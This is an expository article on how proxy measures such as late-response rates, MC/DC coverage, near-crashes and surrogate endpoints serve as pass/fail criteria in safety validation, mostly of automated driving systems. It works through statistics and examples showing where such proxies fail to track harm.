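# Quantitative proxies as pass/fail criteria in safety validation, and how to check them in the field

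## Why safety claims are tested through proxies

Safety validation means showing, usually before release, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. People typically want to know a rate of harm, such as deaths per mile driven or catastrophic failures per flight hour. For many systems that rate is too low to measure in any test a developer could run, so engineers measure a stand-in, called a proxy, and declare a pass when it meets a set threshold. They do this for car brakes, aircraft software, exhaust emissions, chemical plants and medical AI.

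A developer might claim that an automated driving system (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions) kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in US crashes over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving in 2013. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014. Even a system ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had about an 87 percent chance of killing nobody, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the fleet was as safe as human drivers.

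### The parts of a claim

Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians, and the tolerable rate of serious injuries is one per 100 million miles. Suppose also that the car meets a pedestrian conflict, a situation in which it must respond to avoid hitting someone, once every 10,000 miles, and that a late response causes a serious injury one time in ten.

The property is what the claim is about, here the rate of serious injuries. The developer cannot wait for injuries, so it uses a proxy, the share of conflicts with a late response. The pass mark is the value that separates pass from fail, and the figures above imply one late response per 1,000 conflicts. The conformance claim is that the braking system meets the required level of safety. A test can show that the proxy met the pass mark. Inferring the conformance claim from that result requires an argument that relies on the one-in-10,000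 and one-in-ten figures, which the test does not measure.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which proves that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which ensures that it fulfils its intended purpose in its operating environment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) takes this distinction from earlier work. For a safety claim, validation means that the system is safe in its intended use. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did what its designers wanted, but the behaviour broke traffic law, and a safety recall followed.

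The road-vehicle standard closest to this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because a sensor cannot perceive the scene well enough or a specification left something out. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. Much of the vocabulary of vehicle safety validation comes from these two documents.

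Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the ISO standards, harm means injury to people; UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes damage to property and the environment. An acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk considered acceptable, such as the one serious injury per 100 million miles above. Choosing that level requires a principle of tolerable risk, for instance that a machine should be at least as safe as a human driver. A validation target is a value to reach in testing, such as a number of failure-free hours, that the developer uses to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. The safety case is the full structured argument, including evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

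That environment is called the operational design domain, and it covers the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A harm rate means little unless its domain is specified. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) warns that comparisons between automated and conventional vehicles are likely to be biased unless both sets of data come from the same domain. For example, data from a robotaxi confined to dry city streets are a poor match for a national average that includes icy rural roads and motorcycles.

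The standard's wording is looser than these definitions suggest. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) traced how its terms depend on one another and found that "hazardous behaviour" has no definition, although several other terms rely on it. They also found that "acceptance criterion" is defined in terms of harm to people but is elsewhere applied to vehicle behaviours and events. In the braking example, one serious injury per 100 million miles corresponds to one late response per 10 million miles, so a reader who confuses the two rates is wrong by a factor of ten. Putze and colleagues add that the clauses on evaluating risk and planning validation do not require anyone to quantify risk, so a developer can claim conformity on a qualitative argument alone.

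### The zero-failure rule

A short derivation shows how much testing a direct demonstration would take. Suppose harmful events arrive independently, at a constant average rate r per mile. The number of events in t miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rt). To show with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a developer needs a distance so long that a system with rate r or worse would get through it without an event at most 1 − C of the time:

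e^(−rt) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the exposure needed, measured in miles, hours or encounters, is three divided by the rate. The confidence level limits how often a bad system passes by luck, which is different from the probability that a system that passed is safe.

At the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, because it assumes that no deaths occur. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death, and a system ten times safer would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore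 also worked through more realistic questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the 100-car fleet has to show, at 95% confidence (distances in millions of miles, driving time in brackets) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, with no events seen | 275 (12.5 years) | 3.9 (2 months) | 1.6 (1 month) |
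| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8,800 (400 years) | 125 (5.7 years) | 51 (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11,000 (500 years) | 161 (7.3 years) | 65 (3 years) |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing a claim about injuries takes about a seventieth of the driving. That is the statistical case for proxies, and it holds only if injury rates reliably indicate death rates.

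The human benchmark changes over time, but not enough to make the direct test practical. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.34, the rule requires roughly 224 million miles. A fleet of 2,000 cars on RAND's schedule would cover the 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But 2,000 cars on public roads looks much more like a deployment than a test that precedes one, and if they were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill about three people over that distance.

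The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the system will drive later. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, derive the same formula from a worked example in ISO 21448 and stress that it applies only when the test routes cover enough of the situations the system will meet, including those nobody thought of. The same condition applies to simulated miles, which developers often cite. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a mileage total means little without evidence of which road types, traffic and weather the simulation covered, and that random testing cannot supply enough evidence however many miles it covers.

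*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that people commonly regard the accident-free operation needed to demonstrate safety as unaffordable. For cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a human to take over, a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing as for current driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues note that, for these cars, the established way of deriving the test distance gives a distance nobody could drive. They reviewed ten ways of cutting the mileage and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

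### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier and in a harsher form. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement formally excluded software faults. They thought this exemption unreasonable when everything else had a number. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because across 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life it leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

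The zero-failure rule requires three billion hours of testing here, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for some period without failure, they can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of prior observation.

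In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure was 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They then considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improving trend. Using failure data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would by itself take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

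Other kinds of evidence help less than one would hope. Engineers can build several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote, but the calculated reliability holds only if the versions fail independently. In experiments they did not, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A good track record is also weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion of it should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, which is far below what an airliner needs.

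In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the procedure that judges its outputs could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

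Littlewood and Strigini disagreed more sharply with two groups of colleagues. One group held that probabilities are useless for design faults and that assurance should rest on better practices. The other took the infeasibility result as a defence of certifying software on existing good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between sets of practices requires arguing about which leads to fewer accidents, which is already an argument about probability. This objection is hard to answer. A proxy with no stated link to the rate of harm therefore adds no support to the original safety claim.

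### What proxies offer, and what they leave open

The most obvious reason to use proxies is that the harms they stand in for are rare. In the braking example, a direct test of the serious-injury rate requires 300 million miles without a serious injury to reach 95 percent confidence. A test of the late-response rate, with a pass mark of one in 1,000 conflicts, requires 3,000 conflicts without a late response. Encountering that many conflicts on ordinary roads would take 30 million miles, but a developer can stage them on a track or replay them from recordings. The reduction from 300 million to 30 million miles relies on the assumption that one late response in ten causes a serious injury. Replacing the remaining miles with staged or replayed conflicts assumes that these are as hard for the car as real ones.

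Measuring harm directly also means waiting until it has happened. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call crashes, injuries and deaths lagging measures. They contrast these with leading measures, which track behaviours such as traffic infractions that correlate with harm and occur more often, so safety can be judged earlier. By one count that Koopman and Widen cite, the San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, so a safety record that counted only injuries would have missed them, even though the delays already put people waiting for help at risk.

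Managers and regulators also need a definite answer on whether to release a system, and an estimate with a wide error range does not give them one. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that under ISO 21448, developers break the overall acceptance criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Each target can then be passed or failed, but a pass does not remove the uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to persist even with better test methods, and recommended pilot studies and rules designed from the start to change as operating experience came in.

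How much a pass shows about safety depends first on whether the proxy tracks the property. Suppose a software update leaves late responses at one in 1,000 conflicts but concentrates them at higher speeds, where half of them cause serious injury. The car still meets its pass mark, but serious injuries occur at five times the tolerable rate. Putze and colleagues raise this problem with the worked example in ISO 21448. The example treats conditional probabilities, like that of serious injury given a late response, as known from field data, although they can depend on the system under test.

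The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the monitoring it calls for includes checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. For the braking car, somebody would have to count conflicts, late responses and injuries on real roads, along with the miles driven, and compare them with the one-in-10,000 and one-in-ten figures behind the pass mark. The car would therefore have to record late responses even when nobody was hurt. Safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds tied to single claims in the safety case, are one way to organise this work.

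## Choosing a proxy

The developer of the braking car counts late responses, but it could instead report how much of the software its tests exercise, how often the detector misses a pedestrian, how close the car comes to people before it slows, or how many minor collisions it has. These proxies differ mainly in how many steps separate the measurement from an injury.

### Engineering evidence and component performance

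Evidence about how engineers built and tested the system is furthest from harm. One example is structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests execute. Aviation's strictest version is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each true-or-false expression in the code, called a decision, the tests must show that each of its simple true-or-false parts, called conditions, can change the outcome by itself.

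*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) works through the decision "A or B". Three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and neither true. Comparing the first and last tests isolates the effect of A, and comparing the second and last isolates the effect of B. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, while covering every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, a number found in real airliner code, the minimum is 37 tests. Covering every combination would take 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at 100 tests per second.

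US aviation guidance calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. NASA requires 100 percent MC/DC for safety-critical components. Hayhurst and colleagues attribute the reliance on coverage to the lack, at the time, of an objective test measure of software quality.

A program can reach full coverage and still be wrong. If the designers forgot a requirement, there is no code for it and so nothing to cover. Tests can also run code without checking what it does. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) forced branches in eleven open-source Java projects to go the wrong way. For 18 percent of the branch outcomes that the tests covered, no test failed. Some of those changes were harmless, and the projects were not aircraft programs, for which the guidance also expects testers to compare behaviour with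 the requirements. Even so, the result shows that a coverage figure can include a lot of code whose behaviour the tests don't check.

ISO 26262 has comparable measures for electronics. Its single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related parts' failure rate that remains after excluding faults that could cause the hazard on their own and that no safety mechanism catches. If the parts fail 500 times per billion hours, and 4 of those failures would disable the brakes without warning, the metric is 1 − 4/500, or 99.2 percent. This is above the 99 percent that the standard sets for its highest integrity level. Parts that failed ten times as often would score the same with 40 dangerous failures, so the standard also sets a target for the absolute rate of such failures. Neither figure covers hazards that occur without a hardware fault, such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian.

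The detector's miss rate does cover that case, but it depends on the share of night scenes in the test set. If the detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night, it misses 3.8 percent on a test set with one night scene in ten, and 11 percent in a city where half of all conflicts happen after dark. The miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted per video frame or per pedestrian. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of twenty will usually find that person a fraction of a second later, unless the misses cluster on the same people, such as those in dark clothing.

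### Behaviour and minor outcomes

Behavioural proxies describe what the whole car does in traffic. The best known is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. When one follows the other, time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, closes at 10 metres per second, so its time-to-collision is 2 seconds.

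How dangerous those 2 seconds are depends on the brakes and the road. If the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 8.3 metres of the gap to match the cyclist's speed, which leaves 1.2 seconds to react. On a slippery surface that halves its braking, it needs 16.7 metres, which leaves a third of a second to react. Time-to-collision also misses the danger of following too closely. A car 5 metres behind another at the same motorway speed has a closing speed of zero, and so no finite time-to-collision, but it will crash if the leader brakes hard.

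Post-encroachment time suits situations where road users' paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot where they could have collided and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car reaches that spot 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds, whether the car was travelling at 10 or 40 miles per hour. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that neither measure distinguishes the road user who created the danger from the one who responded to it.

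Hard braking has the same defect, but data on it is very easy to collect. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used data from Google's Android Auto to count how many times per mile vehicles decelerated beyond a set threshold on roads in California and Virginia. They observed hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes.

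The link between hard braking and crashes was about ten times stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, with 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. The comparison is also between roads, so it identifies dangerous places but cannot show that a car that brakes hard less often is safer. A car could also brake hard less often because it fails to detect pedestrians.

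Some behavioural proxies can be measured without a conflict. According to AutoVision News, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends taking reference values from good human driving, such as the speed and gap at which drivers pass a cyclist. A developer can then compare its own cars with these values every time they pass a cyclist.

Minor outcomes are the proxies closest to serious injury. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider crashes with at least $5,000 of property damage. They suggest that this measure might have high validity in development testing on public roads but low validity on a closed course, where the cars hit balloon vehicles and dummies and somebody has to estimate what the damage would have cost. Even on public roads, the developer needs to know how many such crashes occur for each serious injury. A car that often scrapes parked vehicles at walking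 pace may hurt fewer people than one that rarely hits anything but does so at high speed.

### What early evidence costs

Proxies only distantly connected to harm are plentiful and available early. Engineers can measure coverage as soon as the tests run, and they can test a detector on recordings of pedestrians before anyone builds the car. But measuring the car's behaviour requires a complete vehicle or a good simulation of one, and gathering data on minor crashes requires a lot of driving.

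The cost is a longer chain of assumptions. For the braking car:

serious injuries per mile = conflicts per mile × late responses per conflict × serious injuries per late response

A test of late responses already needs two borrowed factors to estimate the injury rate. A developer that measures only detector misses needs a third, the share of misses that end in a late response, plus an allowance for late responses with other causes, such as slow planning software. If the three borrowed factors could each be twice as high as assumed, the true injury rate could be eight times the estimate. An MC/DC percentage cannot be converted into an injury rate this way, because no accepted factor converts coverage into a failure rate.

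This is a reason to use several proxies at different distances from the outcome. Engineers can use coverage and miss rates to identify problems while they are still cheap to fix. Data on behaviour and minor crashes comes later and can expose a wrong assumption behind the earlier figures.

### RAND's four criteria

To compare candidate measures, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues asked people in companies and government what a good measure needs and cut a long list down to four properties. A measure should be valid (the evidence correlates with safety), reliable (consistent, objective and stable), feasible to collect in reasonable time and at reasonable cost, and "non-manipulatable" (difficult to tamper with or game). They rate specific metrics on these properties as examples.

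| Metric | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Non-manipulatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile on public roads | High | High | Medium | High |
| Crashes above a set depth of damage, per hour of driving | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Breaches of a safety envelope around the car, per customer | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Traffic infractions that the car records, per city block | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
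| Disengagements (a person takes over from the system), per closed-course scenario | Low | Medium | High | Low |

Disengagements show why the last column matters. The safety driver decides when to take over, so a company that wants a better figure can encourage its drivers to intervene less, which makes the test more dangerous. The high rating for envelope breaches is harder to accept because RAND also noted that the car industry had no agreed definition of the envelope. The rating therefore describes what a good version of the measure might achieve.

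RAND adds that the link between proxy and outcome should not depend on the circumstances, for instance by being strong at high speed and weak at low speed. Late responses fail this condition, as seen in the earlier case of the update that concentrated them at higher speeds. Counting them separately by speed would fix much of the problem.

### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have a stricter idea of validity. They often cannot wait for deaths in a clinical trial, so they use a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a variable deserves the name only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true outcome. He turned this into a condition on rates:

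λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

Here λ is the rate of the true outcome at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome, so its whole effect must pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, or the condition would be empty.

Prentice's main example is breast screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the proxy for death. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with one have the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition can make the second harder to meet. Defining a "late" response involves the same trade-off, because timely responses should carry almost no risk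 of injury and late ones should carry the same risk in every version of the software.

A measure that correlates well with safety can still fail as a proxy. For example, an update might make the car brake earlier and much more abruptly, so that vehicles behind sometimes run into it.

| Per million pedestrian conflicts | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Late responses | 1,000 | 500 |
| Serious injuries after a late response | 100 | 50 |
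| Serious injuries after a timely response | 0 | 100 |
| All serious injuries | 100 | 150 |

In both software versions, late responses predict very well which conflicts end in serious injury. With the new software, one late response in ten leads to a serious injury, compared with about one timely response in 10,000. The update halves the number of late responses, bringing their rate to half the maximum allowed. Yet serious injuries rise by half, exceeding the tolerable rate of 100 per million conflicts. Prentice's condition fails because the risk after a timely response depends on the software version. Rear-end collisions can cause harm even when the response is timely, so the proxy misses them.

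Even perfect correlation with the true outcome does not guarantee that a proxy is valid. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) describes a surrogate that correlates perfectly with the true outcome within each group of a trial. Each group's results lie on a straight line, but the line can differ between the two groups, so a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome.

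Correlating effects on the proxy with effects on the outcome across many trials is an improvement, because it compares changes with changes, but it can also mislead. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated trials of cancer screening. When screening affected deaths only through advanced-stage diagnoses, its effects on diagnoses and deaths had a correlation of 0.61. When screening found tumours earlier without making them any less deadly, it prevented advanced-stage diagnoses but no deaths, and the correlation was still 0.41. They concluded that a surrogate needs support from causal reasoning and from separate studies of the points where it might fail.

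*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's condition as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The condition is also awkward to test because it means comparing cases according to something that happened after treatment began. The conflicts in which the new software responds late may be harder than those in which the old software responded late, so the two groups may not be comparable.

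In safety work, the condition is most useful as a prompt to look for ways harm could happen without affecting the proxy. In the case above, an engineer who asked how the update could hurt somebody without a late response would probably have thought of the cars behind and added a count of rear-end collisions. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but useless for comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a link between hard braking and crashes among human drivers is weak evidence of the same link in an automated car, which brakes hard for different reasons.

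### Judging a proxy by its decisions

Two methods from 2026 address the more practical question of how often a decision based on the proxy would match one based on the real target. Both come from online experiments, in which a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and wants to estimate the long-term effect within days.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores a proxy on past experiments. The score gives 60 percent weight to the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-term outcome, 20 percent to how often the two effects have the same sign, and 20 percent to how rarely the proxy points the wrong way within a segment of users. In 80 simulated experiments built from advertising and video data, decisions based on the best proxies matched those of an all-knowing decision-maker 98.4 percent of the time.

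That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the long-term outcome favoured launching in 79 of the 80 experiments, and a rule of always launching would have scored the same. The best proxies also recommended launching in the one experiment where it was wrong, which is the kind of case a safety engineer most needs a proxy to catch. Correlation alone picked the same proxy as the full score.

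Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a set of checks in use at Meta. The checks ask whether the validation data resemble the population of interest, whether proxy and target agree case by case, whether they lead to the same overall estimate, and whether the relationship holds from one setting to the next. In one application, a model predicted which revenue would still be unpaid after 60 days. Across 27 comparisons from past experiments, the predicted effect had the right sign in 23. Meta decided to use the model for the direction of an effect but not for its size. (The company altered its published figures slightly for confidentiality.)

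The other detailed case is more directly about miss rates. Meta wanted to estimate how common scam accounts were on a messaging platform. It had expert labels only for accounts from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were heavily over-represented. One of the three candidate proxies agreed strongly with the experts on that sample. With the sample reweighted to match the whole platform, the three proxies caught only 17 to 32 percent of scams, and Meta rejected them all. A pedestrian detector that developers test mostly on clear, well-labelled scenes could fail in the same way.

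Several of these practices also apply to safety. Developers can check a proxy against past release decisions, examine results for night driving or children separately, and reweight test data to match the roads where the car will operate. However, safety requires stricter tolerances. A proxy that gives the wrong direction in four of 27 cases may be acceptable for revenue decisions, but hardly for decisions about brakes. *PROXIMA* accepts a proxy that gives the wrong direction in up to 70 percent of segments if the overall direction is usually right, but for a car those segments could include cyclists.

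Safety validation also lacks the data these checks need. Darmon and colleagues consider their checks across settings unreliable with fewer than five past settings, and each setting needs a measured target outcome. A car maker may have only a few comparable releases, with almost no serious injuries to compare. *proxymate* also tests statistical agreement, not causal mechanisms, so it would not have predicted the rear-end collisions.

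### A checklist

A developer choosing a proxy should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. What steps lead from the proxy to the harm, and where does the number for each step come from?
2. How could the system hurt somebody without the proxy changing, and which other measure would catch that?
3. Does the link hold across the speeds, lighting and road users in the operational design domain, or does the count need splitting?
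4. Do the test data have the same mix of conditions as the roads where the car will drive?
5. Would two teams measuring the same car get the same figure?
6. How could someone improve the figure without making the car safer?
7. In past decisions where the right answer was no, would the proxy have said no?
8. Can the car log the proxy in service, together with the exposure and the harm it stands for?

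Many attractive candidates fail the last question, and teams tend to ask it late. At Meta, Darmon and colleagues found that the proxy was often missing from the logs or stored in a different data system from the outcome. Late responses can also go unrecorded. If the car uses its own detector to count conflicts, a pedestrian it never detects adds neither a conflict nor a late response to the log. The developer therefore needs a second source, such as people reviewing a random sample of the raw camera recordings.

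## How well near-crashes and other surrogates track serious harm

The pass mark for the braking car assumes that one late response in ten causes a serious injury. Traffic researchers have tried for decades to measure ratios like this. They call the frequent event they count (such as a near-crash) the surrogate event, and the rare event it stands for (such as a severe crash) the target event. They usually find that the two are associated, but often weakly. The number of near-crashes per severe crash also varies so much between kinds of situation that a single ratio can be badly wrong.

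### Finding dangerous places

Engineers began studying conflicts between road users in the late 1960s. Trained observers traditionally recorded them by hand at intersections. For the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), Gettman, Pu and colleagues tried to replace the observers with a simulator. They simulated the morning peak at 83 urban four-way intersections with traffic signals in British Columbia and used software to identify conflicts from the vehicle paths. They then compared the conflict counts with crash histories based on insurance claims.

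The Federal Highway Administration's brief *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* reports a modest match between conflicts, meaning simulated near-misses, and crashes. Ranking intersections by each gave a Spearman correlation of 0.463, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Conflicts explained 41 percent of the variation in crash counts, while models that used only average daily traffic explained 68 percent. The comparison somewhat favored the traffic models, because the simulation covered only part of the day and the traffic figures covered all of it.

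There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash, and the ratio varied by type of conflict. The simulation produced too few conflicts between crossing paths, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and these did not correlate significantly with crashes. The counts also depended heavily on the simulator. Gettman and colleagues modelled five of the intersections in four competing programs, which produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts for the morning peak at one intersection. In all four programs, some vehicles drove straight through each other. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, later called the method's practical results "not consensual". They pointed out that developers build these simulators to study traffic flow and leave out some of the behaviour that matters for safety.

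Data from real vehicles can test surrogates without a simulator. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2026 Safe Mobility Conference Proceedings* (2026), Jason Anderson of Portland State University describes mapping where connected vehicles braked, steered, rolled or turned abnormally and comparing those locations with known crash hotspots. Anderson concludes that such data can complement crash records and reveal risk at a finer resolution. The published abstract gives no correlation coefficient, so it is weak evidence for how closely the two maps agree.

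*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) examines New Jersey's interstate highways, using more than 8.5 million vehicle records and about 45,000 police-reported crashes from the second half of 2024. Each additional harsh-braking event on a one-mile segment was associated with about 1 percent more expected crashes. The threshold for "harsh" was a deceleration of about 0.2 g, which is far short of emergency braking. Many of the events clustered near toll plazas and complex interchanges, where drivers have to slow down anyway. Like the comparison of California and Virginia by Li and colleagues, the result identifies dangerous roads but does not predict how many crashes a car will have.

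*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that surrogate measures in general can rank situations by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because their correlations with crashes change with the context, the threshold and the study design. A safety claim about an injury rate needs an estimate of absolute risk.

### Near-crashes in everyday driving

Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record ordinary trips for months or years. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran a large one in the United States. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, a dozen algorithms searched 5.5 million trip files for possible events, and reviewers confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes.

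The way researchers find near-crashes affects what they can learn from them. A search for hard braking, for instance, tends to miss cases where a distracted driver never braked and avoided a crash by luck. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, looked for this kind of bias in a US project, the 100-car study. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the driver's car struck the one in front and near-crashes in which it almost did. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* used the same project and found a strong relationship between the factors that contributed to crashes and those that contributed to near-crashes. Both findings can be right, because inattention may contribute to both kinds of event even if the near-crashes that researchers selected develop differently from the crashes.

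Virginia Tech researchers have since tried to improve the match by grading near-crashes by severity. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) sets out four levels based on relative speed, time-to-collision and the type of conflict, with some room for the rater's judgement. Raters agreed with each other more after training. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) then applied severity ratings to 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2. The researchers compared each level with crashes and with samples of normal driving, and used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to test which variables predicted the events. They concluded that near-crashes are a valid substitute for studying crash risk at high and moderate severity. They also concluded that more work is needed on extreme crashes, which include many of the deaths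 that safety claims are about.

*Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study*, another SHRP 2 project, looked at drivers instead of events. Sensation-seeking and a questionnaire score for traffic violations correlated at around 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Part of that gap may be statistical, since most drivers in a study have no crashes and counts of rare events are noisy. But a company that selects or retrains drivers because they have many near-crashes should expect a smaller effect on crashes than on near-crashes.

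### A multiplier for each scenario

Adding up near-crashes of different kinds can also mislead, even if each kind is a good surrogate for its own kind of crash. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, estimated the number of near-crashes per severe crash in several SHRP 2 scenarios. It was about 16 when a car turned across another's path and about 115 when a car was closing on the one in front, which they call rear-end striking. One turning near-crash therefore corresponded to as many severe crashes as about seven rear-end ones.

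Suppose a fleet has 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 turning near-crashes a year. At these ratios, each group corresponds to ten severe crashes. The operator then installs a system that prevents 80 percent of the rear-end events and none of the turning events.

| | Near-crashes before | Near-crashes after | Near-crashes per severe crash | Severe crashes before | Severe crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
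| Rear-end striking | 1,150 | 230 | 115 | 10 | 2 |
| Turning across path | 160 | 160 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,310 | 390 | | 20 | 12 |

Near-crashes fall by 70 percent, but severe crashes fall by only 40 percent. A system that instead prevented 80 percent of the turning events and no rear-end ones would also prevent eight severe crashes but cut near-crashes by only 10 percent. Judged by total near-crashes, the first system would look much better, although both prevent the same number of severe crashes.

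The correction is to divide each count by the ratio for its own scenario, which Bärgman and colleagues call a multiplier, and only then to add:

severe crashes = (rear-end near-crashes / 115) + (turning near-crashes / 16)

After the system is installed, this gives 230/115 + 160/16 = 12 severe crashes. Using an average ratio would still give the wrong number. Before the change, the fleet had 1,310 near-crashes and 20 severe crashes, or 65.5 near-crashes per severe crash. At that ratio, the remaining 390 near-crashes predict about six severe crashes, half the correct number.

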